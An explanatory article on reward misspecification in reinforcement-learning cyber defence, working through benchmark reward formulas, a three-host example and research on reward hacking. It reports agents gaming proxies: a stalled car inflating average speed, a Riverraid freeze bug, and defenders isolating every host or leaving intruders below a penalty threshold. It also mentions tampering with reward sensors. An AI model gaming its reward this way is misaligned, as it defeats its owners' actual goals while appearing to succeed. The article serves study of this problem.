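# Reward misspecification in reinforcement-learning cyber defence: why agents follow the reward and not the security goal

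## How does a reinforcement-learning agent learn to defend a network?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. The method produced programs that beat expert humans at Atari games, Go and the video game Dota 2. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), reinforcement learning has also become the main method in autonomous cyber defence over the last five years. This field aims to build software that can respond to a network intrusion without waiting for a person.

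The agent's score is called the reward, and a person has to write its formula. Reward misspecification occurs when that formula doesn't match what the network's owners want, so the agent can raise its score while defending the network worse.

### The defender, the attacker and the users

Most experiments in the field involve three kinds of agent. The defender, or blue agent, is the learning agent that protects the network. The attacker, or red agent, is a simulated intruder that usually follows a fixed script. In CAGE 4, one of the field's standard benchmarks, that script is a table of probabilities. For example, once the attacker has scanned a machine in a part of the network it has already explored, it tries to break in 75% of the time and otherwise checks whether the machine is a decoy. Simulated users, or green agents, generate the ordinary traffic. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026)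 warn against leaving out green agents in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal work.

The defender chooses from a small set of actions. It can monitor the network for new alerts or analyse a single host (a machine on the network) for signs of malware. If it finds malware, it can remove the malicious process or restore the host, which means rebuilding it from a clean image. It can also isolate a host from the rest of the network, or place a decoy, a fake service that attracts intruders and reveals their presence. The stronger actions also disrupt legitimate users. Restoring a host removes the attacker but interrupts whoever was working on it, and isolating a host blocks honest users along with the intruder.

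Real administrators have far more options than this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2023 report with the Alan Turing Institute that even ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings apiece, allow a thousand possible actions.

### What the defender can observe

The state is the complete condition of the network at a given moment, including every file, process and connection and everything the intruder controls. No defender receives all of it, partly because it is too large. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, so engineers reduce the state to a short list of numbers called the observation. The harder problem is that intruders hide and honest users leave traces similar to theirs.

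In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built a test network of eight hosts in which the defender receives a new reading for each host every five seconds. The reading shows how many new alerts the host raised, whether it is up, whether a decoy is running there, whether anything has touched a trap, and when any exploit attempts or decoy contacts occurred. It does not show whether the intruder has taken over the host or gained administrator rights, or what the intruder did last. An administrator's routine health check also produces a port scan that looks just like an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session that overlaps the intruder's session in the log.

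This kind of task is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action. The defender sees only the observation, so it may need to carry an estimate of the hidden state from one step to the next. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained such a defender for a replica of an industrial network. According to Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026), the agent receives six packet counts per interval, maintains 500 running guesses about the state of the network, and came close to the performance of a comparison agent with full visibility. However, the defender updates its guesses with a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a defender facing a real intruder would rarely have.

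A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and in this field often a tiny one. The main network in the winning CAGE 2 competition entry took in 62 numbers, passed them through 64 hidden units and output a probability for each of 36 actions. CSET counted 6,372 adjustable parameters in it, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo.

### Reward and return

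At each step the defender also receives its reward. Hicks and colleagues give a typical example of such a formula: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for making no intervention. Training does not aim at the best reward on the next step, however. It aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run of the scenario), with later rewards counting for less:

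G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Take an episode of four steps with a discount factor of 0.9. An intruder takes over a host (−2), the defender restores it (−1), and for two quiet steps the defender leaves the network alone (+0.1 each). The return is

−2 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 0.1 ≈ −2.75.

If the defender instead keeps watching while the intruder holds the host, with a penalty of 2 on every step, the return is about −6.88. Restoring the host clearly gives a higher return under these rewards, so a defender that maximises return will learn to do it. The result also depends on the discount factor. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 90% at 0.99, so a low discount factor understates the harm of slow-moving attacks.

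### The training loop

The policy starts out with arbitrary parameters and acts more or less at random. Training then repeats a cycle.

1. The defender plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the training program records every observation, action and reward.
2. For each action, the program compares the return that followed with the return it would have expected from that situation. A second neural network, trained alongside the policy, usually supplies the expectation.
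3. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which did better than expected become more likely in similar situations, and actions which did worse become less likely.
4. The defender plays a new batch with the altered policy.

Using the numbers above, suppose that a pattern of alerts has usually led to a return of about −4. In one episode the defender restored the host and the return was −2.75, which is 1.25 better than expected, so the program slightly raises the probability of restoring when it sees that pattern. One episode is weak evidence, since the attacker may have been unlucky, so each change is small. The CAGE 2 winner played 20,000 steps between updates.

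Two algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly, as in the cycle above, and limits how much each update can change them. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the return of each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Hicks and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, think the main difficulty is expressing a network-defence problem as observations, actions and rewards, rather than choosing an algorithm.

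The reward gives the defender little information. In Du and Kiekintveld's experiment, the reward formula penalises both the attacker's progress and disruption to users, but the defender receives only the total. It can't tell from a low reward whether an intruder or a needless reboot was the cause, and training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the total.

### Why training takes place in cyber gyms

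Agents train in simulation partly because they learn by making mistakes, and an untrained agent restoring servers at random would disrupt a working network. They also need a lot of practice. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained their defenders on 2 million simulated steps. The test network they later used for evaluation delivers new events every 30 seconds, so the same amount of practice there would have taken nearly two years. CSET timed one common simulator at roughly four milliseconds per step, including the agent's choice of action. At that speed, 2 million steps take a little over two hours.

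Researchers train defenders in cyber gyms, which are simulators that take an action, calculate its effect on an imaginary network and return an observation and a reward. The name comes from a software format that OpenAI released for reinforcement-learning research. The format lets one group build a simulator and another train agents in it.

Three gyms matter most for the evidence on rewards. Yawning Titan, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) supported, is a deliberately abstract simulator that lets researchers quickly change the network's layout, the actions and the reward. CAGE 2 is the second in a series of public competitions built on CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. In it, a single defender protects thirteen computers. In CAGE 4, the fourth competition, a team of five defenders protects an enterprise network while simulated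 users work on it.

Simulators gain speed by leaving out realistic detail, such as login delays, commands that partly fail and most of the irregularity of real traffic. A policy can come to depend on quirks that exist only in the simulation. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early result from CybORG's developers, whose simulator-trained policies succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator, a network of virtual machines running real software. To avoid using a simulator, Du and Kiekintveld collected three days of experience in an emulated network, fitted a model of the network's behaviour to it, and trained the defender mostly on episodes generated by the model. The defender's losses were about half those of two standard algorithms given the same amount of computation. Du and Kiekintveld call this setting an "operational network", but they state explicitly that it had no real users or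 attackers.

### How far the field has come

Security teams already routinely automate responses with playbooks, which are scripts that isolate or rebuild a machine when a particular alert fires. Rice and colleagues note that playbooks operate in production without a person in the loop. An engineer writes the playbook's response, and a colleague can read it before anyone switches it on. With a learned defender, the engineer instead writes the reward, and training produces the response as thousands of numerical parameters. Nyberg and colleagues can list the actions their agents took, but say they cannot directly interpret the behaviour the policies encode.

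Using reinforcement learning to respond to cyber attacks is still at the research stage. CSET found in 2023 that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. There could be deployments that their owners have not disclosed, but the public record of the best-funded programmes is consistent with that statement. Frazer-Nash, an engineering firm that leads part of a Dstl research programme, claimed in a 2024 white paper to have shown that autonomous defence is feasible on "representative" networks. About six months later, in the firm's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025), the programme's goal was still a concept demonstrator, although the firm considered several of its concepts ready to support human defenders. Dudman and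 Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, say the same line of research aims at "generation-after-next" concepts for military platforms.

Announcements from 2026 point to more automation but do not change this situation. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, plans to protect critical infrastructure with AI agents. The plan concerns AI agents in general and is years from operation. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to begin with the lowest-risk actions, which often means using software that advises a person and takes no action itself. The KTH group's next step is an industrial testbed. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement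 Learning for Cyber Defence*, regard better evaluation methods as a prerequisite for deployment.

The trial by Nyberg and colleagues gives the clearest idea of what a learned defender can do outside a simulator. They set up 37 virtual machines on a test range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency and ran an automated attacker for two hours at a time. Each defender could either switch a host off or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. They tested one reinforcement-learning agent trained on clean data, another trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, and a hand-written rule that responds to every alert. Five people with experience of log analysis did the same job with the same two responses. The total cost is the damage from the attack plus the loss of availability that the defender causes. The table gives the mean total cost per episode with simulated users present,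 and lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that heads for one target |
|---|---|---|
| No response at all | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, clean training data | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, noisy training data | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The agent trained on noisy data beat the rule against both attackers, though its results against the wide-ranging one varied a lot between episodes. The agent trained on clean data did worse than the rule. Against the more focused attacker, doing nothing scored better than any automated defence, and the human operators only matched that score. Only two or three people faced each attacker, so their averages are rough, but the gap between them and the automated defenders is large.

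False alerts account for most of that gap. Ordinary users set off alarms, and the automated defenders shut down healthy machines in response. Against the focused attacker, the agent with clean training data held attack damage to 1,435, the lowest of any defender, but caused 11,770 in lost availability. Nyberg and colleagues see promise in the approach but call it "far from being practical to a real organization". They point to the false alerts and also caution that a single measure of losses may not capture what a network's users and operators need.

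## Why does training follow the reward and not the security goal?

Training compares returns, which contain only what the reward formula counts. If the formula leaves out something the network's owners care about, training cannot take it into account. The mathematics of the policy gradient, the method PPO builds on, shows why.

### Where the designer's wishes enter the update

Write θ for the policy's parameters, τ for one complete episode and G(τ) for that episode's return. The policy's average return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return:

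J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) × G(τ)

Changing the parameters doesn't change the return of any particular episode. It only changes how likely each episode is. That probability is a product of two kinds of factor: the simulator's probabilities (what the attacker does next, which alerts fire) and the policy's probabilities for the actions it takes. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The simulator's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish under differentiation and leave the policy gradient:

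∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) ]

Here π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) is the probability of taking action aₜ after observation oₜ, ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over episodes played with the current policy. The sum over steps is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The return determines how far the episode moves the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the return is negative.

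The designer's choice of simulator, observations and actions also determines which episodes can happen. For example, a defender with no isolate action will never isolate a host. But G(τ) is the only term that ranks episodes. Two designers who wanted different things from the same network would get the same update if they wrote the same reward formula.

PPO's refinements make the updates steadier, but the reward is still the only information about which outcomes the designer wants. The same is true of a DQN, which adjusts its prediction for an action towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

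### A three-host example

An invented network has three hosts, and an episode lasts ten steps with no discounting. The owners want hosts that are both clean and reachable, so the security intent is worth +1 per step for each host that is both, up to a maximum of 30. The designer finds it easier to count intrusions and writes a proxy reward of −1 per compromised host per step. We can compare three policies on both scores.

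| Policy | Compromised hosts (average) | Other hosts offline (average) | Proxy return | Intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate everything at the start | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore a host when it raises an alert | 0.5 | 0.2 | −5 | 23 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 0 | −20 | 10 |

Of the three policies, isolating everything earns the highest proxy return but is the worst for the owners, because it makes the network secure but unusable.

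Suppose the defender makes one choice at the start of an episode, isolating everything with probability p and otherwise restoring on alert, and that a single parameter controls p through the logistic function. The formula then gives a gradient of p(1 − p) × (return from isolating − return from restoring). At p = 0.5, the proxy gives 0.25 × (0 − (−5)) = +1.25, so the update makes isolation more likely. If only the proxy were replaced with the intent score, the gradient would be 0.25 × (0 − 23) = −5.75, and the update would make isolation less likely.

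The proxy correctly ranks restoring above doing nothing, so a designer who tested only those two policies would find no fault in it. A defender that began by doing nothing and then learned to restore would improve on both measures. If it then discovered isolation, its proxy return would rise by another 5, but its intent score would drop from 23 to 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

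This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its common form, the law says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Hicks and colleagues apply it to evaluation in cyber defence, where the average reward per episode shows how well a defender has optimised the reward function, so it can't also be independent evidence that the function was right.

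The obvious fix is to penalise downtime by having the proxy also subtract c at each step for every clean host that is offline. Isolating everything now scores −30c, restoring scores −5 − 2c, and doing nothing still scores −20. Restoring scores highest for any c between about 0.18 and 7.5. At c = 1 the proxy equals the intent score minus 30, so both rank every possible policy the same way. This works only because the example defines the intent in full. A designer who has never quantified how bad an hour of downtime is would not know which value of c to use.

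### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues give a formal test. Take two reward functions, with average returns J₁ and J₂, and some set of policies. The pair is hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ strictly improves performance under one reward and strictly worsens it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and improving a policy under one can never make it worse under the other.

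The original proxy fails this test because it ranks restoring and isolating in the opposite order from the intent scores. With the downtime charge set at c = 0.8, the three policies score −24 (isolate), −6.6 (restore) and −20 (nothing). Their intent scores of 0, 23 and 10 give the same ranking, so the repaired proxy is unhackable on this set of three policies.

Adding one more policy makes the proxy return and the intent score disagree. Under this policy, the defender chooses at random at the start of each episode, restoring on alert with probability one third and isolating everything with probability two thirds. Its average proxy return of −18.2 is better than that of doing nothing, but its average intent score of about 7.7 is worse.

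The main theorem in the paper shows that this is no accident. It rests on the fact that the average return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy does so. In the three-host network, two counts are enough: C, the number of host-steps spent compromised, and O, the number spent clean but offline. The repaired proxy is −C − 0.8 × O and the intent is 30 − C − O. Every policy is a point on a plane with C and O as its axes, and each reward divides the plane into parallel lines of equal return.

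The two sets of lines have slightly different slopes, so moving in some directions raises one return and lowers the other. For example, removing 0.9 compromised host-steps and adding one offline host-step raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the intent by 0.1. If the available policies leave room to move in every direction around some point, then a policy lies in that direction and the rewards are hackable. The only exceptions are when one of the rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or when the two are equivalent, ranking all policies identically.

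Any policy that gives every action some positive probability can be changed slightly in every direction, so a proxy is safe over all policies only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Considering only policies with near-optimal returns, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain a region where policies can be changed in every direction.

The result is much weaker when the agent can reach only a few policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any finite set of policies that differ in what they visit, every reward can be paired with an unhackable one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans, although it scores some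 plans equally that the owner would rank differently. A reward that covers only the attic does reverse the ranking, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Omitting things from the reward is safe only when all of them combined matter no more than any single item it includes. A reward that omits the availability of a whole network will rarely meet this condition, because availability matters too much.

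There are other reasons not to read the theorem as a forecast. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. It also leaves out the size of the harm, so the repaired proxy counts as hackable even though a small step in the bad direction harms the owners very little. The proof covers finite problems in which the policy can see the full state, which a network defender cannot. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. They do establish that a designer cannot assume a proxy is safe because it leaves out only details, and they recommend validating a learned policy before deploying it.

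### What happens when the optimiser gets stronger

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiments on how often training finds the bad policies. The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling a few cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the results on the true reward. They also varied the agents' power, mainly by changing the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

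Pan and colleagues report that the true reward fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from the slip road by slowing the other traffic slightly, but larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Its passengers never arrived, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the main road moved faster.

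Longer training also eventually lowered the true reward with a Riverraid proxy that is not among those five, after both rewards had risen for a time. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic while the proxy return stayed about the same. Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. The more useful finding for a designer is that a reward can look safe with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one, sometimes with little warning. Defenders in cyber gyms have mostly been very small neural networks.

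Pan and colleagues also found that most of their proxies correlated strongly with the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made this the basis of a different definition. They start from a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

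r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃) × (R − mean of R) ] / (σ̃ × σ) > 0,

where R̃ is the proxy, R is the true reward, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes formulas that nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy also supplies a threshold, so that a merely mediocre result does not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

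The three-host network fits it well. Suppose the base policy is to restore hosts on alert, and that at each step one host is compromised with probability 0.5 and, independently, one other host is offline with probability 0.2. The correlation between the original proxy and the intent is then about 0.78, which would reassure most designers. But the policy that maximises the proxy still isolates every host, and it scores 0 on the intent, compared with 23 for the base policy. The correlation held only while most clean hosts were reachable, and optimising the proxy led the defender to a state in which none were.

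Whether a defender counts as hacking its reward depends on the base policy it is compared with. If the base policy is to do nothing, a defender with an intent score of 11 is not hacking its reward, even though a simple restore rule would have scored 23. For a security team, the sensible base policy is probably the response it already uses.

Laidlaw and colleagues retested three of the 2022 tasks and found that agents trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy. They then tried a penalty for states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

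| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, agents trained on the flawed proxies beat the base policy in all three tasks and came close to the ideal in two. However, these results are for the best penalty strength of those tested, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The results also depend on what the penalty measures. In the insulin task, a penalty on the difference in individual actions did not improve on the base policy. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each moment still led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, because the small differences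 accumulated. None of the three tasks involves network defence.

### Do agents optimise reward?

The training algorithm updates the defender's parameters towards a higher average return. Once trained, the policy maps an observation to action probabilities. The reward is not normally among its inputs, and the live network it defends has no program that computes one. People who work on reinforcement learning often say that agents optimise reward, which is accurate for the training algorithm but misleading as a description of the trained defender.

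In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training does not generally produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His reason is that a reward only strengthens whatever computation came before it. For example, an agent rewarded for putting away rubbish develops habits for finding and moving rubbish. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent was already choosing actions because they bring reward.

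Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because selection acts equally on everything that accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive.

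Critics accept much of the mechanism but dispute how far it goes. The red-object case assumes that reward and task always coincide during training, but they differ when the reward is misspecified. A policy whose behaviour tracks the reward will then score higher than one that tracks the task, and the update will favour it. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, such as PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A DQN is a plausible example, since it explicitly picks the action with the highest predicted return. Turner also said he had not yet analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model, which may know about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

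Distinguishing learning from acting resolves part of the disagreement. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that an agent whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. An agent that keeps learning does both at once.

Turner's account seems right for the small PPO defenders common in cyber gyms. A defender with fixed parameters won't search for new loopholes in its reward after deployment. It will repeat what training strengthened, including any loophole it found during training, and correcting the reward formula has no effect until someone retrains the defender. What it learns also depends on exploration, because training cannot strengthen an action that the defender never tried.

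His argument does not make a wrong reward safe. The defender can learn to isolate all three hosts without a concept of reward if isolating hosts went with higher returns during training. It uses an ordinary action that the designer gave it, and the reward program calculates its score correctly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a different problem, in which agents tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that feeds into it. A defender whose reward counted alerts could tamper with that information by disabling a sensor.

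### Four failures that look alike

A misspecified reward is one of four faults that can make a trained defender perform badly, and each fault needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Return in training | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | Measure the intent separately in the same simulator | Change the reward or restrict the policy |
| Right reward, wrongly generalised goal | High | Change a condition that never varied in training | Train on more varied conditions |
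| Exploited simulator flaw | High, sometimes implausibly so | Run the policy in an emulator or another simulator | Fix the simulator |
| Failure to optimise | Low | Score a hand-written policy with the same reward | Improve the training |

A wrong reward causes harm even under the exact conditions of training. In the three-host network, someone who counted reachable hosts would see the problem without changing the attacker or the simulator. Such a reward can be written in many ways. For example, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that designers often reward the steps they believe lead to a goal along with the goal itself.

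**A wrongly generalised goal** can arise even when the reward is perfect. Suppose the attacker always enters through the same laptop during training. A defender that has learned to restore compromised hosts and one that has learned to restore that laptop will earn identical returns. If a later attacker enters through a server, the second defender will keep rebuilding a healthy laptop. This is the network equivalent of Turner's red object example. Varying the attacker's point of entry during training would help, but rewriting the reward wouldn't, because any formula based on what happened in training would give both defenders the same score.

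**A simulator flaw** lets the defender earn reward from something that doesn't exist in reality. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they survived without flying anywhere. Hicks and colleagues warn of the same risk in simplified cyber gyms. The categories can overlap, as they do here, because a reward for passing checkpoints would have made the bug useless to the agents.

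**Failure to optimise** is easy to mistake for a bad reward. Reinforcement learning often produces policies much worse than the best available. Suppose a defender in the three-host network learned to do nothing, for a proxy return of −20. A simple restore rule scores −5 under the same formula, so the reward already favoured the better policy and training failed to find it. If instead a policy that experts consider good scores lower than the learned one, the reward may be misspecified.

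The Swedish test-range trial by Nyberg and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell from results alone whether the reward caused a failure. The defender trained without false alerts caused downtime, which could have come from a reward that gave too little weight to availability. But the defender trained with false alerts did much better, which suggests that the training conditions were the cause. Running the first defender again with the false alerts removed would help to test this. If it then left healthy machines alone, the reward was probably not the cause.

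## Where do security rewards go wrong?

Judging a reward function requires knowing what the network's owners want. Hicks and colleagues describe the usual goal of network defence as keeping hosts free of intruders while the system continues to meet its users' needs. Intrusions should be few and short, and services should keep working. The most important assets, such as a customer database or the server that runs a factory, should get the most protection. Investigators also need the logs and disk contents that show how an intruder got in.

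Reward designers can easily forget about evidence. When a defender restores a host, any evidence the intruder left on the disk is lost unless someone has already copied it. Neither the CAGE 2 reward nor the published terms of Yawning Titan's reward give any weight to evidence, so a defender is not penalised for wiping it before anyone can examine it. Adding a reward term for evidence would achieve little on its own, because neither gym has an action for copying a disk.

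Security rewards depart from the owners' goal in five main ways. They leave out a harm, weight different harms arbitrarily, apply thresholds, exclude whatever happens after an episode ends, or rely on imperfect sensors.

### Costs the formula leaves out

*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) uses one of the simplest rewards in the field. At each step the defender receives the share of hosts that the intruder does not hold:

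R = (N − N_c) / N,

where N is the number of hosts and N_c is the number compromised. A perfect defence earns 100 points over a 100-step episode. No action costs anything under this formula, so a defender could restore a healthy machine at every step and still get full marks, even though each restore would interrupt someone's work.

When actions carry no penalty, a defender may never have a reason to do nothing. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also trains defenders in Yawning Titan without penalising actions. It removes the option to do nothing, on the grounds that upgrading a host is always better. That is correct under its reward, but on a real network it would mean maintenance work at every step.

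Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, considered the extreme case. Their simulator uses an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder can take and the defences that block them. The intruder tries to capture certain steps, called flags. A defender that only had to protect the flags could shut off the whole system immediately, which would leave the intruder with nothing to do and honest users with no access. Nyberg and Johnson did not observe this behaviour. They anticipated it, and put a price on every defence:

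reward at each step = −c_d × (defences switched on) − c_f × (flags lost at this step)

The first penalty applies at every step while a defence stays on, so a long disruption to users is penalised more than a short one. The second applies only once, when the intruder captures the flag, so the penalty is the same whether the intruder holds it for one step or for the rest of the episode. The defender can retake a lost flag by switching on a defence, but that adds a penalty at every later step and earns nothing unless the flag leads on to others.

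### Arbitrary exchange rates

A designer who adds a penalty to the reward also has to choose its size. Because the reward combines all harms into a single number, the penalty sizes determine how much of one harm is treated as equal to a given amount of another, even if nobody has thought about the comparison.

The default reward in Yawning Titan is a good example. The simulator came out in July 2022, according to its public project page (Dstl, *YAWNING TITAN*, 2022). Researchers can rewrite the reward, but it has built-in values. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the main ones but leaves out some finer conditions.

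| Action or state | Points |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a host | 0 |
| Reduce a host's vulnerability, or make it safe | −0.5 |
| Restore a host | −1 |
| Add a fake host | −8 |
| Isolate a host | −10 |
| More than 30% of hosts compromised | −1 per compromised host |
| Vulnerability reduced | +4 × the reduction |

Bates and colleagues call these values arbitrary and find no clear justification for their sizes. The penalty for adding one fake host equals the penalty for rebuilding eight real ones. A defender loses 10 points for isolating a host, however long the host stays cut off. Under the listed reward terms, a defender that isolates one host at the first step of a quiet 100-step episode and then does nothing finishes with −10 + 99 × 0.5 = +39.5 points, even though one user has been offline throughout.

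*Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) describes the same reward more fully, adding that the defender also gets 5 points for reducing the number of isolated hosts. This gives it a reason to reconnect them. Because it loses 10 points for isolating a host, it can't gain points overall by repeatedly isolating and reconnecting the same one.

Another arbitrary choice is to give unequal assets the same weight. Hicks and colleagues warn about rewards that treat restoring a user's host and restoring an operational server as equivalent. CAGE 2 does this, since the formula in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) deducts one point for a restore on any host. The share-of-hosts reward also values every machine equally. An earlier version of that reward, which *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* attributes to Collyer and colleagues,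 deducted 100 points for the loss of a high-value host. In a network of 20 hosts, the penalty for losing an ordinary host for a whole 100-step episode is 5 points. Losing the high-value host would then be as bad as losing all 20 for the entire episode, which may be about right for some servers and far too much for others.

The rates matter because they determine when a defender acts. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, point out that "rewards for attack detection with penalties for false positives" can describe formulas that produce very different behaviour. A short calculation shows how different. Suppose responding to a real attack earns 1 point and responding to a false alarm costs f points. If the probability of an attack is p, responding is worthwhile when

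p × 1 > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (1 + f).

The defender should respond when an attack is more than 9% likely if f = 0.1, more than 50% likely if f = 1, and more than 91% likely if f = 10. The same verbal description fits both the first defender, which shuts machines down on slight suspicion, and the last, which waits until it is almost certain.

Nyberg and Johnson set their penalties to ensure that defending is worthwhile in the simulated game. The agent loses 1 point per step for each defence it has switched on, and the penalty for losing a flag is 1.5 times the total time an intruder would need to complete every step in the graph. Losing a flag therefore takes away more points than switching on a defence at the very start. These penalties don't measure what an outage or a theft would cost a real organisation, so a security team would need to supply those figures itself.

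### Thresholds

When a reward depends on a threshold, changes that don't cross the threshold have no effect on the reward. In the table of Yawning Titan's reward, compromised hosts carry no penalty until they make up more than 30% of the network. In a network of ten hosts, the defender is therefore not penalised when an intruder holds three of them.

Suppose the intruder already holds three hosts and spreads no further. A defender that does nothing for 100 steps earns 100 × 0.5 = +50 points. A defender that restores the three hosts and then does nothing for 97 steps earns −3 + 48.5 = +45.5, so leaving the intruder in place scores higher than removing it. If the intruder takes a fourth host, the idle defender's reward drops from +0.5 to −3.5 per step. The formula therefore strongly discourages a fourth compromise but gives the defender no incentive to reverse the first three.

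The full reward may not produce this result. Acuto and colleagues report that the defender also loses points for doing nothing when "a lot of" hosts are infected, but they give no number. If this is the same rule as the penalty above 30%, the idle defender keeps its 50 points. If it is a separate penalty that starts at a lower level, the total would be smaller. They also mention a reward for removing the intruder from hosts. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a host and forgoes the 0.5 for doing nothing, so any bonus above 1.5 points per host would make cleaning up the better choice. The +50 is calculated from the listed terms and does not describe how a trained defender behaves.

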